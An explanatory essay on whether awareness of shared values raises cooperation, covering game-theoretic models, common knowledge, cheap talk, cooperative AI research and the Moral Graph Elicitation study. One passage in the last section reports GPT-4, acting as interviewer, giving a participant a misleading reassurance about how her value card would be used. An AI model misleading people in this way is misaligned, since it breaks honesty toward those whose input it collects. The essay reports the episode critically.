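# Making shared values visible to people and AI agents, and whether it increases cooperation

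## Values that are shared but not seen

People often care about the same things as their neighbours, colleagues or opponents without knowing it, and the AI agents that act for them can be equally unaware. The parties may then miss an arrangement that would have suited all of them. Political theorists, economists and AI researchers have proposed versions of the same remedy, which is to ask the parties what they value, find where the answers overlap, tell everyone, and build agreements on the overlap. Whether this increases cooperation is an empirical question that is easy to get wrong, because people can endorse a shared statement and still refuse to give anything up for one another.

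The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union may have been a case of this kind. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, drew on a survey of the US Senate, answers from people who stood in for Soviet political elites, and declarations by both sides, and concluded that the superpowers faced a "perceptual dilemma". The paper disputed game theorists' usual assumption that each superpower was better off arming whatever the other did, even though both would have done better if both had disarmed. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, gave the dilemma three conditions: each side prefers mutual arms reductions to any other outcome, each wants above all to avoid disarming while the other arms, and each believes that the other would most like to arm alone. Two governments in that position may both keep building weapons even though both would prefer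 mutual reductions.

The evidence for this reading is indirect. The new survey data from 1993 came from members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset, who estimated what Soviet and American leaders wanted. Public declarations are also weak evidence, because a government that secretly hoped to arm alone would still have publicly supported mutual reductions. Plous also grants that the two sides' preferences did fit the older model for much of the Cold War. The arms race therefore illustrates how shared preferences could go unrecognized, but it isn't strong evidence that this happened.

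*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives a smaller example, in which two researchers choose what to work on. The second strongly prefers one problem and would like to work on it with the first. The first is happy with either problem as long as they work together. If both pick the second researcher's favourite, each gets a payoff of 1. If the first guesses wrong and picks the other problem, the first gets 0 and the second gets 0.5. Neither researcher is greedy or hostile, but they lose three-quarters of their possible combined payoff because the first doesn't know which problem the second prefers.

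### Values, preferences and norms

A value is something an agent (a person, an organisation or a computer program) cares about for its own sake and uses as a standard when choosing. A preference is a ranking of options, which can have many causes. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that somebody who puts career before relationships makes the same observable choice whether the cause is ambition or pressure from other people. Impulse, addiction and passing fads also affect choices. They also give the example of a person who looks after their health in order to be there for their children. A record of that person's choices would show a preference for exercise but not that reason for it.

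In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers on making AI systems act in line with human values and found that the literature used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. In their view, values are the most general of the three, people form goals by applying values to a particular situation, and preferences are rankings of the options based on those values and goals.

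A norm is a shared rule or expectation that guides behaviour, and a person can follow a norm while privately disliking it.

A shared value is a value that two or more agents hold, whether or not they know that the others hold it. Agents who share a value may still want different outcomes. Two sisters might quarrel over their late mother's ring because they both treasure it. Interests can also fit together without a shared value, as in the example above, where the first researcher has no special attachment to the second one's problem. In the arms race, Plous studied a pair of preferences, strictly speaking. A shared value such as national survival plausibly underlies them, but this is a guess.

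### Two games

Most arguments about shared values depend on which of two games the parties are playing. In both games, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are a player's own payoff.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: defect | 3 | 1 |
| Stag hunt: cooperate | 2 | 0 |
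| Stag hunt: defect | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. A social dilemma is any situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, but everyone does worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does.

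In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, which is the best outcome for both. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while one who goes for a hare gets a small, safe meal. This is a coordination problem because each player does best by cooperating if the other does too. A player who doubts that the other will cooperate has a good reason to go for the hare.

The two games differ only in the payoff for defecting on someone who cooperates, which is 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in the stag hunt. In the perceptual dilemma, both superpowers are playing a stag hunt, but each believes the other would get 3 for defecting on a cooperator. Correcting that belief would leave them with a coordination problem, which is easier to solve than a social dilemma but would still need solving. Plous suggested a way out through actions, specifically a clear, time-limited series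 of disarmament initiatives.

A positive-sum outcome makes the parties better off in total than their fallback, which is what they get if they reach no arrangement. If the fallback in a prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, with a total of 2, then mutual cooperation raises the total to 4, and each player gains. When only one player defects, the total is 3, which is also higher than the fallback, but the player who cooperated drops from 1 to 0. Dafoe and colleagues conceive of cooperation more strictly, as a set of actions that benefit both sides. They also mention a looser standard from economics, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, which requires only that the winner could compensate the loser, not that the winner does so. In this case, the winner could hand over 1.5 and leave both players ahead of the fallback.

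Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is rare in real life, which would mean that there is usually something to gain by cooperating. They cite a catalogue of the 144 distinct games that two players with two options each can face, when games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes. The overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest, though the catalogue doesn't show how often each game arises in real situations.

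### Private, mutual and common knowledge

Two colleagues share an office, and both want to go home at five. Both stay until seven because each thinks the other would look down on anyone who left early. At this stage they have only private knowledge, meaning each knows their own wish but not the other's.

Now suppose a third colleague separately tells each of them what the other wants. They have mutual knowledge, since both know the fact, but they may still not leave. The first can reason that the second still believes the old story and will stay, so the first would be leaving alone. Suppose instead that the third colleague tells them both together over lunch. Each now knows, knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows that they know, and so on. This is common knowledge, and with it they can both leave at five o'clock.

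Taken literally, "and so on" means infinitely many levels, which no human mind works through. Dafoe and colleagues think this requirement is probably too strong for people. In practice, two or three levels may be enough, or a confidence of, say, over 90 per cent at each level. People also have shortcuts, such as eye contact, that seem to establish all the levels at once.

More common knowledge can sometimes reduce cooperation. Suppose two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In the tenth round, their choices can't affect any later round, so both defect. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Dafoe and colleagues note that this reasoning reaches the first round only if each player knows the game's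 length, knows that the other knows it, and so on, for as many levels as there are rounds. With fewer levels, cooperation can survive.

### From awareness to cooperation

The proposal that awareness of shared values helps is really a proposal about five steps in a row.

1. Elicit the values. Somebody has to get the parties to state or reveal what they care about. People find this hard: McKinlay and colleagues report that they struggle to express values apart from concrete examples. A party that expects to bargain may also have a reason to misstate them.
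2. Find the overlap. It can stay hidden even when people talk about the subject constantly. Edelman and colleagues give the example of schools, where political pressure fixes attention on test scores. Debate then turns on how to raise the scores, and nobody puts into words a common goal such as bringing up creative or well-rounded citizens.
3. Make it known. The parties have to hear about the overlap and also believe it. Between rivals, words may not be enough, and a party may need what economists call a costly signal, an action too expensive to fake.
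4. Agree on an action. Two drivers heading for each other both want to avoid a crash, but each would rather that the other swerved. They can talk as much as they like and still collide.
5. Keep to it. In the prisoner's dilemma a player who has promised to cooperate still earns more by defecting. A commitment, meaning a promise backed by something that makes breaking it costly or impossible, can close that gap. Dafoe and colleagues point to the pressure on countries in a pandemic to go back on agreements to share supplies.

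The chain fails if any step fails. If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, all five would succeed about one time in three. How hard each step is depends on the case. The two researchers need little beyond the third step, because the choice is obvious once the first researcher knows what the second wants. In a stag hunt the fifth step is easy, since nobody profits from abandoning a partner who is cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma the parties can complete the first four steps and still break the agreement.

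### What studies measure

Researchers who test the idea measure at least five different things. Endorsement is agreement with a statement, often a common-ground statement, which is one written or chosen so that people on different sides would accept it. Attitudes are what people think or feel about an issue or about each other, such as trust or warmth. Stated willingness is what people tell a researcher they would do. Costly cooperation is measured by what a party gives up, in money, time or advantage. Total welfare is the sum of what everyone affected gains and loses, including outsiders. For example, when two firms discover a common interest in high prices, the outcome is positive-sum for them but bad for their customers.

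A result on one of these measures is weak evidence about the next. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) used several of the measures on the same people. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, for sessions of 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, which measured endorsement, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room had agreed, even though they earned money for guessing well.

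The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number for their session. Afterwards every man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service, so signing her up had a modest monetary cost. Among the men who were not told the number, 23 per cent gave up the gift card, and the correction raised this figure by 9 percentage points. In phone calls three to five months later, men in the corrected group more often said they would sign their wives up for driving lessons, though this measures only stated willingness. They also more often reported that their wives had applied for jobs (up 10 percentage points from 6 per cent) and had interviews (up 5 points from 1 per cent).

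Bursztyn and colleagues found no statistically significant change in wives' employment outside the home, though the estimate was positive and the study was too small to be conclusive. They did not ask the men for their own opinions again after the correction, so they cannot tell whether those opinions changed. An estimate of total welfare would also have to include what the wives gained or lost, which a count of job applications does not measure.

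### Where the idea comes from

The idea has at least three sources. The one closest to AI is cooperative AI, a research programme named by Dafoe and colleagues that studies how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. They organised it around four abilities that roughly correspond to the five steps: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. They also argued that machine learning researchers had focused too much on games like chess and go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In their citation analysis, 10 to 15 per cent of machine learning's references to multi-agent work were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

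Dafoe and five co-authors made the case to a wider readership in a 2021 *Nature* commentary, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". They thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's article *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021).

Supporters of deliberative democracy, an older idea, hold that citizens should settle public questions by giving one another reasons, and they expect some people to change their minds as they do so. Dafoe and colleagues instead take each agent's fundamental preferences as given and ask how the agents can do better together.

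The third source is work on value-aware agents, which are programs that represent human values explicitly and use them to make decisions. This work includes Edelman and colleagues' "thick models of value", structured descriptions meant to separate lasting values from passing wants, and much of the literature that McKinlay and colleagues reviewed. McKinlay and colleagues open their review with the claim that understanding each other's values enables people to cooperate despite different backgrounds and interests. They take this as a premise and did not set out to test it.

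## How knowing about shared values can change a choice

Maria and Tom live on either side of a small park, and both love it. The neglected park is worth 1 to each of them. An hour of clearing litter adds 2 to the park's value for each of them, but whoever does the work loses 3 in time and tiredness. If both do an hour, each ends up with 2. If only Tom does, Maria ends up with 3 and he ends up with 0.

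These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. The litter may stay where it is even though Maria and Tom share a value and know it, because each does better by 1 by staying at home, whatever the other does. Economists and psychologists have suggested several reasons Maria could change her mind. She may care about Tom's payoff as well as her own, she may hate to let down someone who is doing his share, or she may expect Tom to choose as she does. Knowing that they share a value plays a different part in each case.

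### Caring about the other player

People often cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, in experiments and in ordinary life. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* offers altruism as one possible explanation. An altruist has what economists call social preferences, meaning that other people's outcomes affect how she ranks her own options.

Suppose Maria adds *w* times Tom's payoff to her own. If Tom clears litter, joining him gives her 2 + 2*w* and staying at home gives her 3. If Tom stays at home, going out alone gives her 3*w* and staying in gives her 1 + *w*. In both cases she does better by clearing litter if *w* is more than one half, because cooperating always lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises Tom's by 2. Above that threshold, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is her better choice whatever Tom does.

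Knowing whether Tom cares about her doesn't change Maria's choice here. With a weight of 0.6, she clears litter even if she is sure that he won't and that he doesn't care about her, and with a weight of 0.4 she stays at home no matter how much she hears about his concern for her.

This assumes she knows what is good for Tom. If she thought he was indifferent to the park, she would expect her work to leave her 1 worse off and do nothing for him, and learning that he loves the park could lead her to do the work. Discovering a shared value might also make her fonder of Tom and so raise the weight, but that is a guess about psychology that the arithmetic can't settle.

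### Cooperating if the other does

Now suppose that Maria gives no weight to Tom's payoff in general but would feel bad about sitting at home while he worked. This feeling lowers her payoff for defecting when he cooperates from 3 to 1.5, and no other payoff changes.

| Maria's payoff | Tom cooperates | Tom defects |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest only: cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Self-interest only: defect | 3 | 1 |
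| Weight of 0.6 on Tom's payoff: cooperate | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Weight of 0.6 on Tom's payoff: defect | 3 | 1.6 |
| Loss of 1.5 from letting Tom down: cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Loss of 1.5 from letting Tom down: defect | 1.5 | 1 |

Maria is now a conditional cooperator, someone who cooperates if she expects others to. If Tom is one too, they are in a stag hunt. Let *q* be the chance Maria gives to Tom cooperating. Cooperating gives her 2*q* on average, and defecting gives her 1.5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 0.5*q*. Cooperating is at least as good for her as defecting when *q* is two thirds or more.

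For a loss of any other size *g*, the same steps give a threshold of 1/*g*. If she loses 2 by letting Tom down, being 50 per cent sure of him is enough. If she loses 1.1, she has to be about 91 per cent sure, and if she loses less than 1, no amount of confidence is enough.

Here awareness can change the choice. Maria may believe that only half the people in her street would feel bad about letting a neighbour down, and that the others never help. She then puts Tom's chance of cooperating at one half at most, so she stays at home. If she learns that Tom would feel bad, her estimate may rise above two thirds. But it may not, because Tom faces the same calculation and will only go out if he expects her to.

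In *Cheap Talk*, a survey of the theory of costless communication, Farrell and Rabin (1996) interpret the experimental evidence as showing that people with moderate sums at stake treat the prisoner's dilemma as a coordination problem. That isn't true everywhere. In an experiment Charness (2000) reports in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, students in Barcelona cooperated in only 10 per cent of their choices in a prisoner's dilemma. Some of them may have been conditional cooperators who expected their partners to defect, and the data would not distinguish them from selfish players.

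### Expecting the other to choose alike

*The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* (Fischer and Savranevski, 2023) gives a rule for when to cooperate that doesn't depend on altruism or guilt. Let *s* be the chance that both players make the same choice. If Maria cooperates, she gets 2 with probability *s* and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2*s*. If she defects, she gets 1 with probability *s* and 3 otherwise, for an average of 3 − 2*s*. Cooperating is therefore better when *s* is more than 0.75.

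In general the threshold is (T − S)/(T − S + R − P), where T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for cooperating alone. If T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 3/4.

In an ordinary expected-value calculation, Maria's estimate of how likely Tom is to cooperate stays the same whatever she does, and she gains 1 by defecting however high or low that estimate is. Under the similarity rule, her estimate depends on her own choice. When *s* is 0.75, she gives Tom a 75 per cent chance of cooperating if she cooperates and a 25 per cent chance if she defects. His cooperation is worth 2 to her, so the 50-percentage-point rise is worth 1, exactly what she gives up by cooperating.

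Many game theorists think this is a mistake. Maria and Tom decide separately, so her going out may be a sign that he is going out too, but it can't cause him to. Whether or not he is out in the park, she is better off by 1 at home. If she went out for the sake of the sign, she would be like a sick person who avoids the doctor because people who stay away from doctors tend to be healthy.

*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (Sasidevan and Sinha, 2015) defends a version of the similarity argument. Anatol Rapoport and Douglas Hofstadter had each argued that identical rational players must choose alike and should therefore cooperate. Ken Binmore had objected that this argument excludes the outcomes in which the players choose differently, and so turns two decisions into one joint decision. Sasidevan and Sinha reply that the standard theory contradicts itself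 because it assumes that the players are equally rational and know it, but then allows one player's choice to change while the other's stays the same.

In their alternative, each player picks a probability *p* of cooperating and assumes that the other will pick the same *p*. All four outcomes remain possible, since two people who each toss a coin can get different results. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each player expects to earn 1 + *p*, which is highest when *p* is 1, so both cooperate. When the lowest payoff is 0, both cooperate with certainty if T is at most twice R. If T were 5 instead of 3, each would cooperate with a probability of three quarters.

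This answers Binmore's complaint about missing outcomes but not the deeper objection. If Tom is certain to cooperate, Maria still gains by staying at home, and Sasidevan and Sinha block that move only by assuming that her reasoning can't differ from his. In a long-running philosophical dispute over this point, evidential decision theorists let an agent treat her own choice as evidence about other things, while causal decision theorists count only what the choice causes. The similarity argument is most plausible for two copies of one deterministic computer program with the same input, which can't choose differently. Two people who love the same park are much less alike than those copies.

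The rule can also mislead anyone who estimates *s* by counting how often people choose alike. It works only if cooperators are as likely as defectors to meet someone who makes the same choice. Suppose nine people in ten stay at home whatever anyone else does. Two strangers will then choose alike 82 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold. But a cooperator would meet another cooperator only one time in ten and earn 0.2 on average, while a defector would earn 1.2.

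The rule may work better as a description of behaviour, since Fischer and Savranevski found that players' impressions of similarity after a short encounter helped predict their choices. Shared values would then matter as a cue. Maria would take Tom's love of the park as a hint that he thinks as she does, and she could easily be wrong.

### Why both may need to know that both know

Awareness of shared values matters most when cooperation is conditional, meaning that people cooperate if they expect others to. This raises the question of how much the parties must know about each other's knowledge. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) separates coordination problems from free-rider problems such as the prisoner's dilemma. Solving a free-rider problem requires changing what people want, for instance by punishing those who don't contribute. In a coordination problem, communication can be enough without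 changing what anyone wants, as long as each person knows the others have received it.

Chwe gives Egypt as an example of a government that understood this. In 1977 President Sadat tried to raise the price of bread, which had stayed the same for many years, and major riots followed. Later the authorities gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaf had shrunk, but they couldn't tell how many others had noticed, and people are more willing to protest when they expect others to join them.

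Chwe also uses common knowledge to explain why close-knit groups are often better at acting together. News travels slowly through these groups because everyone keeps telling the same few people, but your friends know each other, so you have a good idea of what they have heard.

In *Culture, Circles, and Commercials*, Chwe (1998) called common knowledge necessary for solving coordination problems. The best-known argument for this claim is in *The Electronic Mail Game*, where Rubinstein (1989) showed that even a very long exchange of messages can leave two players unable to coordinate. The argument holds for the simple stag hunt, in which a joint catch is worth twice as much to each hunter as a hare, so a hunter should go after the stag only if the other is more likely than not to do the same.

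Suppose a stag is in the forest on half of all days, and only one of the hunters, Ada, can see whether it is there. If it is, her computer emails Ben's, his computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. The hunters then reason as follows.

1. If Ben receives nothing, there is probably no stag, so he goes for a hare.
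2. If Ada sees a stag but receives no confirmation, either her email went astray (a 10 per cent chance) or it arrived and Ben's confirmation went astray (a 9 per cent chance). It is therefore slightly more likely than not, 10 to 9, that Ben received nothing and is going for a hare. Ada goes for a hare too.
3. If Ben receives the first email but no answer to his confirmation, the odds are again 10 to 9 that it was his confirmation that went astray. In that case Ada is in the position described in step 2 and is going for a hare, so Ben does the same.

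The same reasoning applies after any number of emails. After twenty, Ada and Ben both know about the stag, each knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels, but they still hunt hares. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to more realistic timing of messages and to more than two players.

Rubinstein described the example as paradoxical, and real hunters would probably set off after one or two confirmations, which fits the view of Dafoe and colleagues that a few levels are usually enough for people. The problem also depends on how the news travels. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose that in the stag hunt a third person emails Ada and Ben separately, and each email has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost. When Ben receives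 his, he can be 90 per cent sure that Ada has hers. That is well above one half, so both go hunting whenever both emails arrive. Each hunter therefore needs enough confidence that the other has heard and will act on the news, but not, strictly, common knowledge. One announcement to everybody gives them that confidence more reliably than a chain of private confirmations.

A field study supports the same conclusion. According to CASBS, a research centre at Stanford University, a researcher named Arias arranged for villagers to hear a radio soap opera either on a CD player at home or in public, over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. Public listening changed attitudes to violence against women, while private listening had no significant effect. The two may differ in other ways too, since people listening in public can discuss what they hear and may watch each other's reactions.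 The study also measured attitudes, which people can change without giving anything up.

### When talk can be believed

The obvious way for Tom to let Maria know what he values is to tell her. Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and binds nobody. Farrell and Rabin disagree with economists who dismiss cheap talk as worthless for that reason, and also with those who assume that parties who can talk will reach a good outcome.

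In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a firm has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and only the applicant knows how able she is. If she would be happy in the demanding job only with the ability to do it, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless, the firm learns nothing from her claim to be able. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. "I care about this park too" is not self-signalling if the speaker mainly hopes that someone else will clean the park.

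Most cases lie between these two, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes them. Suppose a resident knows how much money a park needs, somewhere from 0 to 1 with every amount equally likely. A council officer wants to spend exactly what the park needs, and the resident wants 0.1 more than that. For each of them, the loss is proportional to the square of the gap between what is spent and what they want. If the officer took precise figures at face value, the resident would add 0.1 to every figure. If the officer subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the resident would add 0.2, and so on, so the officer can't rely on precise figures.

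A vague message can be credible. Suppose the resident says only "low" or "high". The officer takes "low" to mean a need below 0.3 and spends 0.15, and takes "high" to mean a need above 0.3 and spends 0.65. A resident whose park needs 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "low". Saying "high" would get her much more than she wants. The dividing line is 0.3 because a resident whose park needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two budgets.

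How much the resident can convey depends on how far apart their preferences are. If she wants 0.01 more than the park needs, she can credibly distinguish seven ranges, and if she wants 0.05 more, she can distinguish three. If the difference is 0.25 or more, she can convey nothing. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

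Crawford and Sobel's general conclusion is that communication can be more informative when preferences are more similar. Shared values therefore also make people's statements easier to believe. But the model assumes both sides know how far apart their preferences are. People who are trying to find out whether they share values don't know that, and the less they share, the less they can learn about it from each other's statements.

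Even when two parties' interests are perfectly aligned, ignoring everything the other says is always a possible equilibrium. A speaker nobody listens to has no reason to say anything meaningful, which gives listeners no reason to start listening. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd between people who share a language, because listeners start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

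A statement about plans must also be self-committing, which means that the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner", said to a friend who wants to eat with you, is both self-committing and self-signalling. "I'll cooperate" in a prisoner's dilemma is neither. It isn't self-signalling because the speaker wants the listener to believe it whatever she plans to do, and it isn't self-committing because she gains by breaking her word.

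Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk can fail even in a stag hunt. In his version, two hunters get 9 each if both go for the stag and 7 each if both go for rabbits. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8, because she has the rabbits to herself. A hunter who intends to catch rabbits therefore does better if the other goes for the stag, so she would announce "stag" whatever she intended. Her announcement is self-committing but not self-signalling, and Aumann concluded that it carries no information. The argument doesn't apply to the simpler stag hunt, where a hare is worth 1 whatever the other hunter does, but it does apply to Maria and Tom as conditional cooperators. If Maria stays at home, she gets 1.5 when Tom goes out and 1 when he doesn't, so even if she plans to stay at home, she would like him to think that she is coming.

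Farrell answered that it depends on when the speaker decides. If she has already decided to hunt rabbits, Aumann is right. If she speaks before deciding and expects the listener to believe her, keeping her word is her best choice.

Charness tested this with three versions of Aumann's game, in which one player sent the other a written message saying what they intended to do. When the sender wrote the message before choosing and announced the cooperative option, both players chose it in 282 of 315 cases. Without messages, both chose it in 13 to 21 per cent of cases, depending on the payoffs. When senders had to choose before writing, behaviour was closer to what Aumann had predicted. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time and kept 12 per cent of those promises.

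Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) found more support for Aumann in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* According to Charness, their players announced the cooperative option 81 per cent of the time but chose it only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when they couldn't communicate. In a similar game that gave them no reason to mislead each other, they chose it 77 per cent of the time. Both players sent messages in this experiment. Misleading a partner was worth 200 points in a game with a top payoff of 1,000, compared with 10 points and a top payoff of 90 in all three of Charness's versions. Talk helped in both experiments, but probably less where players had more to gain by misleading each other.

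Even a small conflict over which joint plan to follow limits how much talk can help the parties coordinate. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that when both parties want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing it, cheap talk brings partial coordination at best. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, point out that neither this theory nor the experiments with people settles what to expect from AI agents built on large language models.

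### When sharing a value causes conflict

In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant recalls a pledge that King Francis I of France supposedly made to the Emperor Charles V: whatever his brother Charles wanted, he wanted too. Both wanted Milan, and they went to war over it. Kant argued that the desire for happiness can't supply a universal moral law just because everybody has it. Each person wants their own happiness, he reasoned, so the desires have different objects and agree only by accident.

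Francis and Charles could have given identical answers to a questionnaire about what they valued. But their wishes differ when written with names in place of "I" and "my". Charles wants Charles to rule Milan, and Francis wants Francis to rule it, and only one of these outcomes can happen. Two citizens who want Milan to be well governed want the same outcome, so anything that brings it closer pleases them both.

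Suppose Milan is worth 4 to each king, and each would lose 1 by fighting a war and have an even chance of winning it. War is then worth 1 to each on average. If they divided the city's revenues in peace, each would get 2, so a positive-sum outcome exists. It exists because peace avoids the losses of war, and their shared love of Milan contributes nothing to it. If Charles had been indifferent to Milan, Francis could have had the whole 4 without a fight. If one king had cared mostly about Milan and the other mostly about Naples, they could have traded.

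People who each want the same good for themselves can sometimes all have it. Two people who want to be healthy can both succeed, unless both are ill and there is only one dose of the medicine they need. Conflict arises over goods that one party can have only at the other's expense, such as a throne, first place or, for the two sisters, their mother's ring. In the arms race, both superpowers' preferences plausibly came from a shared value, national survival. Each government wanted its own country to survive, and both countries could, but the weapons that made one side feel safe made the other feel threatened.

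People can also want the same state of the world and still have conflicts. Maria and Tom both want a clean park, and they care who cleans it only because whoever does the work loses 3. If they cared only about the state of the park, that loss wouldn't matter to them, and each would clear the litter without asking what the other was going to do.

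## Eliciting values and writing them down

Suppose the council has a computer program ask residents what they value before it redesigns Maria and Tom's park. The program could store a ranking of options, in which both put a clean park above a neglected one. It could store a sentence each typed, such as "green space matters". Or it could store what each looks for in a park. Maria might look for places where her children can meet other children, and Tom for a quiet corner to read in. Only this last record would let the council predict that a new playground will please Maria and annoy Tom.

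Edelman and colleagues argue that rankings and free text are both poor ways to represent what people value. Their alternative, the "thick" model, restricts what can count as a value and how values relate to one another.

### Rankings, free text and thick models

Because rankings reflect influences other than values, some economists exclude choices made under addiction, or correct for bias and missing information. Edelman and colleagues reply that a ranking doesn't show which conditions distort a choice, so economists must rely on a separate view of what is good for people. Researchers face the same difficulty when deciding what to ask. There are too many pairs of options to ask about them all, and to find out whether somebody values integrity, a researcher must already know which choices would reveal it, such as those between telling the truth and being kind.

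Rankings also leave out reasons. One group may rank free speech above content moderation because it thinks open debate helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation higher to protect people's dignity. If they knew each other's reasons, they could argue about them and perhaps find a policy that respects both, but the rankings alone make their dispute look like a difference in taste.

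Free text lets people give reasons, but they often write slogans instead. "Family Values" may be shorthand for a careful position on child welfare, or it may only show which side the writer is on. Readers also have to interpret much of the text for themselves. In one example, a chatbot has been told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass and refusing would help the student learn, so the instruction to be helpful doesn't settle what the chatbot should do.

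This last argument is weaker than the one about slogans, because a longer text could include guidance on exams. Thick models also have to be interpreted, and the best-developed one consists of short texts in a fixed format.

Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences without choosing what they say. They describe four kinds of limit, which can be combined:

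- A rule about content or format can exclude things people want only as a means, such as wealth.
- A value may have to come from situations that people have really faced.
- It may have to stay useful from many points of view, as honesty does.
- A new value may have to improve on an old one, for instance by explaining when honesty should give way to tact.

Each of these limits favors some values over others. A person who sincerely cares about wealth for its own sake could not record that value in this format. The paper also describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. It therefore compares the flaws of rankings and text in widely used systems with the mostly potential benefits of thick models.

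### Moral Graph Elicitation

The most fully worked-out example is Moral Graph Elicitation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) tested it with 500 Americans. All three researchers are also core contributors to the later paper on thick models, so that paper's praise for the method isn't independent support.

They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, if doing so is part of living well and not just a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open, which is just a means to an end, and that it is intimate enough for them to reconnect, which reflects a value.

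Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT and said what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, then interviewed the participant. Its instructions were to move the conversation from opinions to choices. It could ask what the participant pays attention to when choosing, what good a rule is meant to protect, when they had lived by the value being discussed, or what someone they admire would pay attention to.

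One woman first wrote that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. When GPT-4 asked about a difficult decision of her own, she said she had once thought she was pregnant in college, and that she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She remembered how scared she had been. She said she now thinks about how others would feel, and that the Bible helps her stay on the right path.

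GPT-4 turned this into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The card was titled "Religious Adherence", and its summary was that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The woman approved of this only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide its interactions with everybody, but she still said no. When it asked her to think only of her own conversations with ChatGPT, she answered yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and it thanked her for submitting her value.

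The card in the published transcript has no such restriction. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading. The Meaning Alignment Institute, the research group behind the project, wrote in an early report, *OpenAI x DFT*, that the goal was a single model that would work for Republicans, Democrats and people across cultures.

A program then merged duplicate cards, treating two as the same value if people following them would pay attention to exactly the same things. Later, 95 per cent of participants said the merged card represented them well.

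GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which an imaginary person moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. The person counts as wiser if the new value clarifies what really mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that situation. In a question about a boy who won't do his homework, participants thought it wiser to spark curiosity than to teach discipline. Both aim at a sense of achievement, and curiosity seemed the better way to reach it. Participants didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, since neither replaces the other.

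When a majority agreed that moving from one value to another was wise, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the kind of situation it applied to. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

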